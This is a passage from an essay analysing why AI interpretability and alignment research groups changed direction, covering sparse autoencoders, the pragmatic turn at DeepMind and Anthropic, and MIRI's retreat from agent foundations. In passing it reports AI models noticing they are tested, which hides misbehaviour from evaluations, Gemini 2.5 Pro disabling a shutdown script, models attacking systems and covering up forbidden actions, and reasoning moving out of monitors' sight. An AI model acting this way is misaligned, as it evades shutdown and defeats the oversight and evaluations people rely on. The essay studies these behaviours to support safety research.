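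Nanda's argument depends partly on the gap being large, and the team's detailed results weaken it, because five or more features came close to matching the linear probe. Marks's objection also applies to some of the parallel failures. Detecting harmful intent, removing a known body of knowledge and steering towards a chosen concept all start with something researchers have already named, which gives an advantage to a method designed for that one purpose. SAEs were supposed to be most useful when nobody knows what to look for, and these tests barely cover that case. Three failures that share this limitation are weaker evidence against SAEs than three failures on quite different kinds of task.

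But Marks accepted much of the other evidence. He agreed that poor reconstructions and unclear features should lower people's opinion of SAEs if they had expected better. He had also changed his mind after simple methods matched SAEs on tasks where SAEs had seemed to lead. One task was to discover a model's hidden objective, and an ordinary search of the training data by meaning did well. Another was to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's occupations. Researchers had used SAE features for this, but deleting gendered words worked well too.

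By the end, the two sides were closer than they had seemed. A member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to methods that sort data into clusters, which are useful for forming a first impression but not for revealing a model's true concepts. Marks agreed, said he had always treated SAEs that way, and conceded that people who had hoped for a complete account of a model needed to change their views substantially. This agreement helps an outsider judge whether the shift was herding, because Marks reached a similar view of what SAEs can do even though he rejected the team's most prominent test and had different experiments to draw on.

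### Whether the doubts came before the test

A team that has already decided to leave a topic can choose a test that the old method will fail. Registered replications in psychology guard against this by fixing the test and the analysis in advance. The DeepMind team did not publicly fix either one. Its April 2024 update described ways to make SAEs larger and better, but named no practical task on which they would have to succeed. In March 2025, the team published the rule that SAEs should beat simpler methods at something useful, together with the result.

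The team had some doubts about SAEs before it began the project. Nanda had already said that nobody knew how to judge them, and Conmy had taken part in the forgetting study. Even the April 2024 update reported mixed results from using SAE features to steer a model. Smith and colleagues say openly that they ran the project to find out whether SAEs were worth the effort. That isn't suspicious, because people usually test a method when they have begun to wonder about it.

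By its own account, the team looked for a task where SAEs might have an edge, which is less worrying than if it had picked one where it expected them to lose. It also spent further effort trying to improve the SAEs after the first poor results. The team weakened its own case by admitting that it was no longer sure even an ideal SAE should have won. This doesn't prove that the team was impartial, but it is more likely if the team wanted SAEs to succeed, or had no preference, than if it wanted an excuse to stop prioritising them.

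The lack of a test in 2024 may reflect how the team entered the topic more than how it left. For about a year, the team worked on improving a method without publicly stating what would count as failure. Other groups did much the same, which helps explain why researchers produced so many SAE designs before they had evidence on whether SAEs were useful.

### What happened to SAEs afterwards

Later work suggested that an SAE can reconstruct activity quite well without finding the features that make it up, which cast doubt on the scores that had made SAEs look successful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But three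 of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

They then compared ordinary SAEs for real language models with versions whose parts they had wholly or partly fixed at random values. In one version, the feature directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting points.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE held near random directions |
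|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification with SAE features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are easy to overstate because directions that stayed "close" could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, reconstruction accuracy fell to 0.58. Korznikov and colleagues say their results discredit the usual ways of evaluating SAEs, not SAEs themselves. Much of the early enthusiasm relied on scores from those evaluations, so the study does more to weaken the original case for adopting SAEs than to support dropping them.

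It is also a useful check on DeepMind's judgement, because other researchers produced it with a different method. It could not have influenced the 2025 decision, and it avoids Marks's objection, since comparing a trained SAE with a partly random one doesn't require SAEs to beat a linear probe. However, one of the earlier failures is now disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, an annotated rap about interpretability, mentions a reply to AxBench. According to the reply's title, SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering.

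DeepMind never abandoned SAEs completely. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. This is consistent with the team's March announcement that SAEs would remain one of its tools and that research on them still had value. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* says that the team moved most of its effort to other topics after mainly negative results on practical tasks. By then the team had also changed its strategy more broadly, as it explained in December 2025.

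Renewed interest in neurons has since produced a result that supports part of Marks's case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because neurons are part of the model itself, an imperfect second network can't explain why they did worse. SAEs may therefore have lost to linear probes in 2025 partly because the probes had labelled examples, an advantage that any method without them would have struggled to match.

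## Three interpretability teams that changed direction or did not

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to SAEs, one of its tools. On 1 December 2025, the team dropped the larger aim of reverse-engineering neural networks completely. Four days later, a researcher at OpenAI published a case for keeping that aim. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too had shifted towards near-term safety work. The three December statements include dates and reasons, so an observer can test whether the groups reached their positions independently.

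### DeepMind gives up full reverse-engineering

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the Google DeepMind team's new approach. The team's goal is a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Each project should start from a problem that stands in the way of that goal. The researchers should then find a "proxy task", a test on current models that shows whether they are making progress, and try the simplest methods first, even ones that never look inside the model. They may still explore out of curiosity, but the team tries to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

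The team argues, in part, that models had become more interesting to study. By 2025 some could recognise when they were being tested, and some found ways to cheat on tasks, so researchers could study behaviour they had previously only predicted.

The team's other reason is its disappointment with ambitious work, including its own. It learned little about the promise of SAEs in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on them, and it blames this on measuring reconstruction accuracy instead of practical results. There were also obstacles unrelated to SAEs, such as that researchers often can't learn what one part of a model does by switching it off, because other parts compensate. The team doesn't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with more time, but it thinks one more researcher would usually do more good on practical problems.

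The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. The best version of the direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the effort the field had put into them. The DeepMind team concluded that researchers can repair a broken safety test while understanding very little of the model. It acknowledges that the subtracted direction might have contained other concepts that caused the misbehaviour, though it doubts this.

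### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defended the aim that DeepMind's team had just dropped. Leo Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but told a commenter that the views were his own, not necessarily his team's.

Gao argues that understanding a model can answer questions that its behaviour leaves open, such as whether a well-behaved model is secretly pursuing other goals. He compares this to software, where a programmer who can only print a few values at a time may miss mistaken assumptions that a debugger would expose at once. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and thinks many practical methods will certainly break at some point. A researcher who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

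DeepMind's team had complained that ambitious work gives researchers too little feedback. Gao replies that progress on such work can be measured quite well. For example, researchers can write an explanation of when a feature becomes active, use it to predict the feature's activity, replace the real activity in the model with the predictions, and check whether the model still performs as well. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao takes the zeros as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure. The two sides differ mainly in that DeepMind's team would want to know what practical task a better score makes possible.

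As evidence of progress, Gao cites a 2022 paper that explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. OpenAI's newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, as Gao partly concedes, because OpenAI trained special models that were easier to interpret, while the 2022 researchers worked with an existing one.

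A sceptical commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. The commenter added that if the aim shrinks to giving better-supported answers to particular questions, it becomes hard to distinguish from the pragmatic aim. But the commenter liked most of the projects on Gao's list, so the two camps may disagree more about what to call the work than about which projects to pursue.

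### Anthropic's statement a year later

According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of detail.

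One reason is that developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors will have to inspect their internal activity.

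Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation prompted the decision. The team had worked on several of these cases, including one from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey adds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", so developers need better ways to predict what their training will do.

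These arguments are about how newer models behave. They include no reference to DeepMind's change of direction or to any failure of Anthropic's earlier methods. Anthropic had not dropped those methods either. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on SAEs and called them a valuable tool.

Some of Lindsey's examples are too recent to have started the shift. Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026 and the incident in the British test was that July, but the change of priorities had been under way for about a year. By May the team had already used a new method in a safety audit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which trains one copy of a language model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Before Anthropic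 released Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped show that the model sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. The later incidents may have strengthened a decision that Anthropic's researchers had made on other grounds, perhaps including the success with Sonnet 4.5.

### How the reasons compare

| | DeepMind's team | Gao, at OpenAI | Anthropic's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 December 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 3 December 2026 |
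| Position | Work on practical safety problems | Keep aiming for full understanding | Favour near-term safety work, alongside some basic science |
| Main reasons | Slow progress on full understanding, and new behaviour to study | Practical methods will break as models change | Models put less of their reasoning in writing, and more incidents need explaining |
| Failures of earlier methods | Discussed at length | Present methods fail the strictest tests, but are improving | Absent from the safety arguments |

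The two teams that changed direction disagree most clearly about how far to rely on a model's written reasoning. DeepMind's team had found it surprisingly useful. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. This success encouraged the team to try simple methods first and look inside a model only when those fail. Lindsey wants better ways to look inside models because he expects written reasoning to become less informative.

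Anthropic's team could hardly have taken this argument from DeepMind's post. Both teams also drew on their own experiments and models, so their reasons include details that are hard to copy. Gao agrees with Lindsey that behaviour can hide what matters, but he draws the opposite conclusion about full understanding.

### Ties between the groups

The groups had been in close contact well before December 2025. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had set out a shared list of research questions, and its authors included Lindsey and Joshua Batson of Anthropic and Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of DeepMind. Lindsey, Batson and Sam Marks then commented on drafts of DeepMind's December post, and Lindsey and Nanda commented on drafts of Gao's reply. DeepMind's team also named Lindsey and Marks among the people who had made its main points earlier.

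Researchers moved between the groups too. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had worked with Nanda on the 2025 study of SAE classifiers. By the end of that year Engels had signed DeepMind's post, and by May 2026 Kantamneni was a lead author of Anthropic's new method. Bilal Chughtai moved to DeepMind from Apollo Research, which had produced some of the outside evidence against SAEs. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, also linked the groups. MATS trainees produced several projects that DeepMind's post uses as models of good practice. Lindsey supervised one of these projects, led by Christina Lu, who later worked on Anthropic's new method.

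An observer should therefore not count the groups as three separate judgements. By the formula for overlapping findings, three groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth

3 ÷ [1 + (2 × 0.5)] = 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 independent groups.

The correlation value is only illustrative, because nobody has measured it. If it were 0.2, the three teams would count as about 2.1 independent groups, and if it were 0.8, they would count as about 1.2.

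Even 1.5 overstates the support for the pragmatic turn, since Gao argued against it. At the same correlation, the two teams that turned count as about 1.3 independent groups (2 ÷ 1.5). Gao's dissent also deserves some weight, although he speaks only for himself and not for a team. He had discussed his draft with people in both of the other groups and still disagreed, which suggests that he judged the question independently.

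### A common shock, a leader or an employer

The shift could be a reaction to a common shock, since all three groups had new models to respond to. This explanation fits DeepMind's and Anthropic's reasons fairly well, because both teams describe behaviour that earlier models hadn't shown. But they weren't reacting to a single event, since DeepMind's team was responding to what models did in 2025 and many of Lindsey's examples date from 2026. Gao knew of the same developments and still aimed for full understanding, so the new models did not lead every group to the same conclusion.

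Anthropic announced its change of direction after DeepMind did, but Anthropic's work had already influenced DeepMind's. In a talk the day after DeepMind's post, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda began with Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 and said it had influenced his thinking. Lindsey's group of five was already working on practical safety problems while DeepMind's team was writing up its new approach. This suggests that DeepMind's researchers learned from Anthropic's results, and that Anthropic's whole team later moved towards what Lindsey's group had been doing rather than simply following DeepMind.

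DeepMind's researchers had assessed Anthropic's results for themselves, so this was updating. They discussed how the Sonnet experiment could mislead, and considered it alongside several of their own experiments. They also rejected part of Lindsey's way of working. He likes to explore a question freely and use an objective task only as a check at the end, and one of his trainees' projects ran for a month or two without a clear goal. DeepMind's team thought this suited a group with excellent judgement and early access to new models, but advised most researchers to set themselves stricter limits. If they had simply been imitating Anthropic, they would probably have differed from it less.

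Pressure from employers is harder to assess. In DeepMind's post, the team addresses whether it needs to prove itself useful to Google, and answers that it has a lot of autonomy and believes in the new approach. A team under pressure might well write the same thing, so the denial is weak evidence. People outside the AI companies, such as Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for a similar approach. That is better evidence, because their jobs didn't depend on Google.

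Anthropic's new priorities are close to its commercial needs. A company that sells AI models has to audit each model before release, monitor it in use and explain publicly what went wrong after an incident. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written that better interpretability could help block attempts to trick models into giving dangerous information, and that customers in finance and other high-stakes fields hold back because they can't see how AI systems work. Anthropic's team might therefore have moved in this direction even if its older programme had been going well. This doesn't make the research less valuable for safety, since an audit that catches a dangerous model helps both safety and the business.

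When a team's own judgement and its company's needs both favour the same work, the team's stated reasons can't show which one led to the choice. Projects on which the two differ would provide better evidence. For example, the team might pursue an expensive safety question with no use in the next model release, or publish a finding that delays a product. If it dropped such projects while keeping the commercially useful ones, the pressure from the employer would be easier to see.

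However, not all employers push towards short-term uses. In November 2026, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks about buying or working with Goodfire, Nick Cammarata's employer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, which is much closer to Gao's programme than to DeepMind's.

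### The charge of genius worship

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for publicly explaining DeepMind's change. "Most people pivot quietly," he wrote. He had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, and said that was why he left it out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety. He thought the disappointing outcome was foreseeable and that the field should examine its "genius worship" of Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder whose work launched much of this research. He described Olah as a close friend of the community's inner circle.

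So many readers disagreed that Hendrycks added a note saying he was surprised and asking them to mark the parts they rejected. One commenter replied that the criticism was fair but applied to society in general, that heroes can motivate people, and that the problem probably extended to popular ideas as well as popular people. Another argued that a few people have far more influence than the rest and warned against losing sight of this while correcting for hero worship, but agreed that the community overvalues theory and curiosity compared with simple methods that work. The discussion soon turned to the role of great individuals in history, and the replies contained no evidence on whether interpretability researchers had copied Olah.

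Hendrycks at least put his doubts on record early, so they are worth more than hindsight. DeepMind's team supports him on this point, crediting Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at DeepMind, with having been right about many of its new conclusions well before the team was. The field therefore had good criticism for years and was slow to act on it.

Researchers can be slow to change direction without worshipping anyone. DeepMind's researchers blame a preference, which they say they share, for exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques over plain ones. People with the same preference will crowd into the same topic even if none of them copies anyone. The team also tested and sometimes rejected Anthropic's technical suggestions during its SAE years, which worshippers don't usually do. And if researchers had simply been following Olah, they would probably have waited for a sign from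 Anthropic before leaving. DeepMind's team announced its change a year before Anthropic's did, although it had the example of Lindsey's group to encourage it.

Olah is still alive, so nobody can make the before-and-after comparison that was possible when leading life scientists died. To support Hendrycks's charge, someone would need to show that researchers with no ties to Anthropic took up its topics soon after its announcements, gave no reasons of their own, and ignored equally good results from less admired groups.

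His remark about quiet pivots is the more useful part for judging whether a field has herded. If most researchers who change direction never explain why, the three public statements are an unusual sample. Researchers who can give good reasons for changing are more likely to publish an explanation than those who followed a supervisor or a friend. An observer who reads only the published explanations will tend to overestimate how many researchers changed direction because of evidence.

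### Objections to the pragmatic turn

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented on Google DeepMind's post to object to how the team chooses problems. The team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it gives special weight to the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five. Ngo thinks this kind of planning steers people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within a decade.

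Ngo also feared that practical interpretability would drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, instead of making models safer. He saw it as part of a wider retreat in AI safety, in which a generation had stopped trying to solve the central problem. After Shah challenged him, Ngo clarified that DeepMind's approach was more principled than most of the work he had in mind.

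Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements, and that several practical methods could each make the difference between catastrophe and safety. Their main disagreement was over whether such work reduces risk overall. Shah expects it to reduce risk substantially, while Ngo often can't tell whether it helps or harms, and wants more research that could teach people something fundamental about intelligence. Neither offered a result that would settle the matter, and it is hard to think of one that could do so soon.

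Ngo thinks that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, may have taught his generation to judge research by its expected impact, though he suspects this is only part of the story. If he is right, several teams could turn to practical work at about the same time without copying one another, because they had all learned the same way of choosing. Any flaw in that way of choosing would still affect all their decisions, so counting joint papers would make those decisions look more independent than they are.

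A supporter of Gao's programme raised a more technical objection. If developers find an internal signal of bad behaviour and keep adjusting a model until the signal disappears, the model may behave just as badly without producing the signal. Developers can slow this down, for instance by not training directly against the signal, but the commenter thinks the problem limits how useful practical methods can become. Full understanding might be more reliable, because it could reveal the cause of the behaviour and let developers correct it. The objection applies to Anthropic's plans for internal monitoring as much as to DeepMind's approach.

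DeepMind's team accepted some of the criticism in advance. It agreed that the biggest insights may come from undirected work, said that its members disagree about how much of this work to do, and wanted some of the field to continue it. The team argued only that too many researchers were already doing it. But it admitted that it had trouble telling whether full reverse-engineering in particular was overcrowded. This weakens its advice, because whether researchers should switch topics depends on how many are working on each. The advice also creates a risk of herding, since the team invited other researchers to join it, and some may do so because the invitation came from DeepMind.

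The case for full understanding has also improved since 2025, if Cammarata is right that most neurons in large models are already interpretable. DeepMind's team listed superposition among its reasons for thinking that complete reverse-engineering seemed far out of reach, and his audits cast doubt on that reason. They don't weaken others, such as models' tendency to compensate for a missing part. A team that weighs the evidence should therefore reconsider some of its pessimism, but it need not change direction again.

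## The move from agent foundations to experiments on language models

DeepMind's interpretability team could point to tests that its method had failed, but no such test prompted an earlier and larger shift in AI alignment. In the mid-2010s, mathematics about idealised agents was one of the field's leading lines of work. Ten years later, experiments on language models had taken over. Nobody had published a result showing that the mathematics could not work, so an observer can't check whether people left after a refutation and has to rely mainly on the reasons they gave.

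### What agent foundations was meant to supply

Agent foundations is mathematical research on goals, decisions and reasoning in idealised agents, which its supporters hoped would provide a basis for alignment. Most of it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) describes the worry that motivated this work. A superintelligent system would have a reason to acquire resources even if it had no human lust for power, because nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more of them.

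In *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, called the aim of the mathematics "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, some dangers arise only when a system reasons about the real world, which a Go program doesn't do because it reasons only about a Go board. But Soares could not say precisely what reasoning about the real world meant. Standard models of an agent didn't help much, because they draw a clean line between the agent and its surroundings. A real agent is part of the world, is smaller than the world, and has to reason about itself.

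Soares did not expect engineers to build anything directly from the theorems. He valued MIRI's theory of logical induction, which assigns sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, because a few years earlier no one could write down such a theory even in principle. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which became widely useful only after James Clerk Maxwell turned their ideas into equations.

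Agent foundations research rarely produces a clear negative result. An experiment can show that a sparse autoencoder performs worse than a linear probe, but if a concept is still confusing, researchers may just need more time. Soares acknowledged that people had to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract argument, with little support from demonstrations.

### Three changes of course at MIRI

MIRI explained its changes of direction in public, and each explanation mixed evidence about the research with evidence about other things.

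| Year | Change | Evidence about the research | Evidence about timelines or the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Explains new, more engineering-based directions, begun in 2017 alongside agent foundations | Early work kept opening up promising questions, and ordinary engineers could now contribute | Machine learning was advancing fast, and MIRI had more money |
| 2020 | Scales back the new directions | Less concrete progress than expected | Progress was too slow for the time that might be left |
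| 2024 | Puts policy and public communication first | Little technical progress at MIRI or elsewhere | New models were impressive, and politicians had begun to listen |

The new directions included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which neural networks learn. MIRI (2017) attributed the expansion to a changed view of the strategic landscape, so outside developments played a part from the start. Soares thought any AGI built on the principles of existing systems would be too opaque to align. He was optimistic about the alternative and wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

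Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to make it their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Only the last would count against the ideas. He also thought the work was moving too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive, though the same rate of progress might have satisfied him if he had expected AGI in a hundred years.

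Work on agent foundations continued after the newer project failed, and MIRI (2024) later reported that the agent foundations team had stayed the same size over the next two years. But Soares had described the two programmes as different approaches to the same confusions, so the newer project's failure was some evidence about agent foundations.

The 2020 decision doesn't look like herding. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most of the approaches popular elsewhere and did not expect to adopt them. Money doesn't explain the change either, because donors had supported MIRI well that year and it chose not to hold a formal fundraiser. An organisation that depends on donations also has little to gain from announcing that its main project has failed, yet MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) presented the disappointment as the year's biggest news.

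However, outsiders couldn't check what had gone wrong. Since 2018, MIRI had kept most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares justified the policy by saying that the ideas might help people build more powerful AI, that explaining half-formed thoughts took time, and that researchers thought more freely in private. He accepted that donors would find the work harder to judge and that MIRI would get less feedback. The 2020 statement is frank, but because of the policy it includes no failed program or theorem that another group could examine.

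By January 2024, MIRI was even less hopeful about technical research and somewhat more hopeful about governments. Some of its staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected. Yudkowsky's call in *TIME* for a worldwide halt to large training runs had been the magazine's most-read page for a week, and a US Senate forum had opened with the question of how likely its guests thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) condensed this into two reasons, growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope for international agreements.

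Neither reason implies that agent foundations was a mistake. In an autumn 2023 poll, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. A mathematician who expects to have nine years and thinks a proof will take twenty has good reason to stop, even if she is sure the theorem is true. One commenter on the update also doubted that the slow progress showed much about the problem itself. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried to develop an original approach to it, and that many of them shared similar assumptions. Like papers from overlapping teams, their failures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

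MIRI printed an objection from one of its own staff, Lisa Thiergart, in a footnote. She argued that research was still what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that it should hire more people to do experiments. A group enforcing agreement would have been less likely to publish this.

In June 2024 the agent foundations team left MIRI. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The members planned to continue as independent researchers. A staff count would show the loss of a whole team, although its members had not changed their minds about the topic.

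At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research. MIRI had moved from mathematics to politics and never made experiments on language models its main approach, so its statements can't explain why so many other researchers turned to those experiments.

### The argument for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, who had written agent foundations papers himself, made the most carefully reasoned case for working on systems like today's. In November 2016 he argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI, which would use known learning methods and reveal nothing fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this at over 10%, and thought that was enough to make prosaic AGI the largest focus of alignment research.

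Part of his case was that waiting would gain little. Existing ideas for alignment hardly depended on the details that engineers had yet to settle. Even if they did, a researcher could prepare for the likeliest design, and knowing the right design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most

1 ÷ (probability of the likeliest design).

If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one, a researcher who prepares for it now has a quarter of the expected impact of someone who already knows which design is right. Waiting to find out can therefore make her at most four times as effective.

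Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work is about ten times as valuable if AGI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. If the chance of it arriving that soon were 20% (an invented figure), the early case would account for (0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1), or about 71%, of the expected value of the work. Prosaic methods are the most likely route to an early AGI, so it makes sense to concentrate on them even for someone who doubts that AGI is near.

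Some MIRI researchers thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. He added that if this problem had none, it would be important to know, because people would then have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI turned to coordination about seven years later, in 2023, after its leaders had lost hope of a technical solution in time. The two sides disagreed more about whether alignment was feasible than about what to do if it wasn't.

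Several of Christiano's forecasts have held up well. Richard Ngo, who also objected to DeepMind's pragmatic turn, is a severe critic of what the prosaic approach became, so his praise is stronger evidence than a supporter's would be. In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) accepts that AGI is now much closer and that researchers have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence in getting there. He also thinks Christiano was right that AI would improve much more gradually than Yudkowsky had originally predicted. Christiano was only partly right when he guessed that developers would train such systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Companies first built large models that predict text and added reinforcement learning afterwards.

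Christiano's research proposals have done less well. In iterated amplification, his best-known idea, many safe imitators of human reasoning would work together as a more capable system. Its supporters justified reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human ratings of their answers, as a first step towards methods like this. According to Ngo, the next step has more or less never happened.

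A correct forecast about AI also doesn't show which kind of research will make it safe. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2021, Christiano said he had left OpenAI largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work, so even he did not take "prosaic" to mean experimental. Ngo points out that Christiano's argument left out the option of using a deep understanding of intelligence to align a system that engineers built without that understanding. Ngo has become enthusiastic about agent foundations for this reason. A researcher could therefore have accepted every forecast that came true and still continued doing mathematical work.

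A simpler reason researchers turned to experiments was that they finally had something to experiment on. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the company's first paper that they once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation". On this account, language models were a common shock that reached many groups at once.

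But the shock came partly from inside the field. Dario Amodei, who led much of the scaling of OpenAI's models before co-founding Anthropic, had argued that larger models would help alignment research. Ngo adds that in the same first paper, Anthropic's researchers were creating a conversational assistant so they could align it. So some of the people who responded to the new models had helped create them, and the models' arrival can't fully explain those people's choices.

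### Whether easy problems spread faster

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, offered a less flattering explanation in a December 2024 postmortem on the field. He argued that tractable problems won because they spread more easily, and compared researchers to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. People who work on easy problems soon have results, which attract grants and students. Newcomers then learn from them what the field is about, so the whole field could change even if nobody in it changed their mind.

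MIRI's own account supports part of this explanation. Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI's older research could use only an unusual kind of mathematician, and that most people in the field looked at its researchers "kind of funny" for being excited about logical induction. Far more people can run an experiment on a language model. MIRI also stopped publishing most of its work, which made that work harder to spread. Agent foundations may therefore have lost ground partly because its main sponsor published less, which is neither evidence against the ideas nor a sign that people copied one another.

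A commenter on Ngo's essay reported copying more directly, among junior researchers who took up AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. The commenter thought Redwood Research, the group behind much of this work, had chosen it for reasons more specific to its own situation than these newcomers realised, and that many of them partly wasted their time. The commenter also said that small grants and short training programmes had encouraged them to start building things by their third day, when they might have done better to spend six weeks reading about why the work mattered. If this is accurate, Redwood's researchers were updating while many of those who followed them into the same topic were herding. But this is one person's impression, given without figures.

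Tractability can also be a good reason to choose a problem. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to supervise capable AI systems, argued in reply to Ngo that practical uses help researchers tell real insights from illusory ones. He also defended studying simple methods first, because if a more elaborate method seems to work, nobody can say why until they know how well the simple one does. On this view, experiments spread because they let people find out when they are wrong.

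Wentworth and Marks both expect tractable topics to grow, so growth alone doesn't favour either view. Asking newcomers which harder problems they had considered, and why they turned them down, would help. Detailed answers would favour Marks, and newcomers having little to say would favour Wentworth.

### Whether the reasons were rationalisations

Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, published his essay *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* in August 2026. He argues that alignment researchers came to justify their work by its expected effect on how the arrival of AGI would go. Such effects are so hard to estimate that people could find an argument for almost anything they already wanted to do, and others were too afraid of criticising powerful people to object. As a result, he says, researchers who meant to make AI safer did much to speed it up. One example is WebGPT,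 a model that could browse the internet. Several researchers at OpenAI worked on it partly because they thought it would make models more honest, but it became the direct forerunner of ChatGPT.

Ngo's best evidence is that some of the arguments are inconsistent. People at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to AGI than the company's usual reinforcement learning. Yet alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all scaled up language models and then added reinforcement learning. Ngo takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere. The evidence is weaker than that, because someone could sincerely believe that a language model with some reinforcement learning is safer than one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

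The argument about "overhangs" has held up less well. Its supporters said that faster progress now would use up easy improvements and so prevent a more dangerous leap later. Ngo observes that they tended to apply it to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other part would hold progress back. Marks thinks most of Christiano's arguments for his past work still look solid, but agrees that the ones about overhangs seem bad or half-baked in retrospect. This concession is more convincing because Marks works at one of the companies Ngo criticises.

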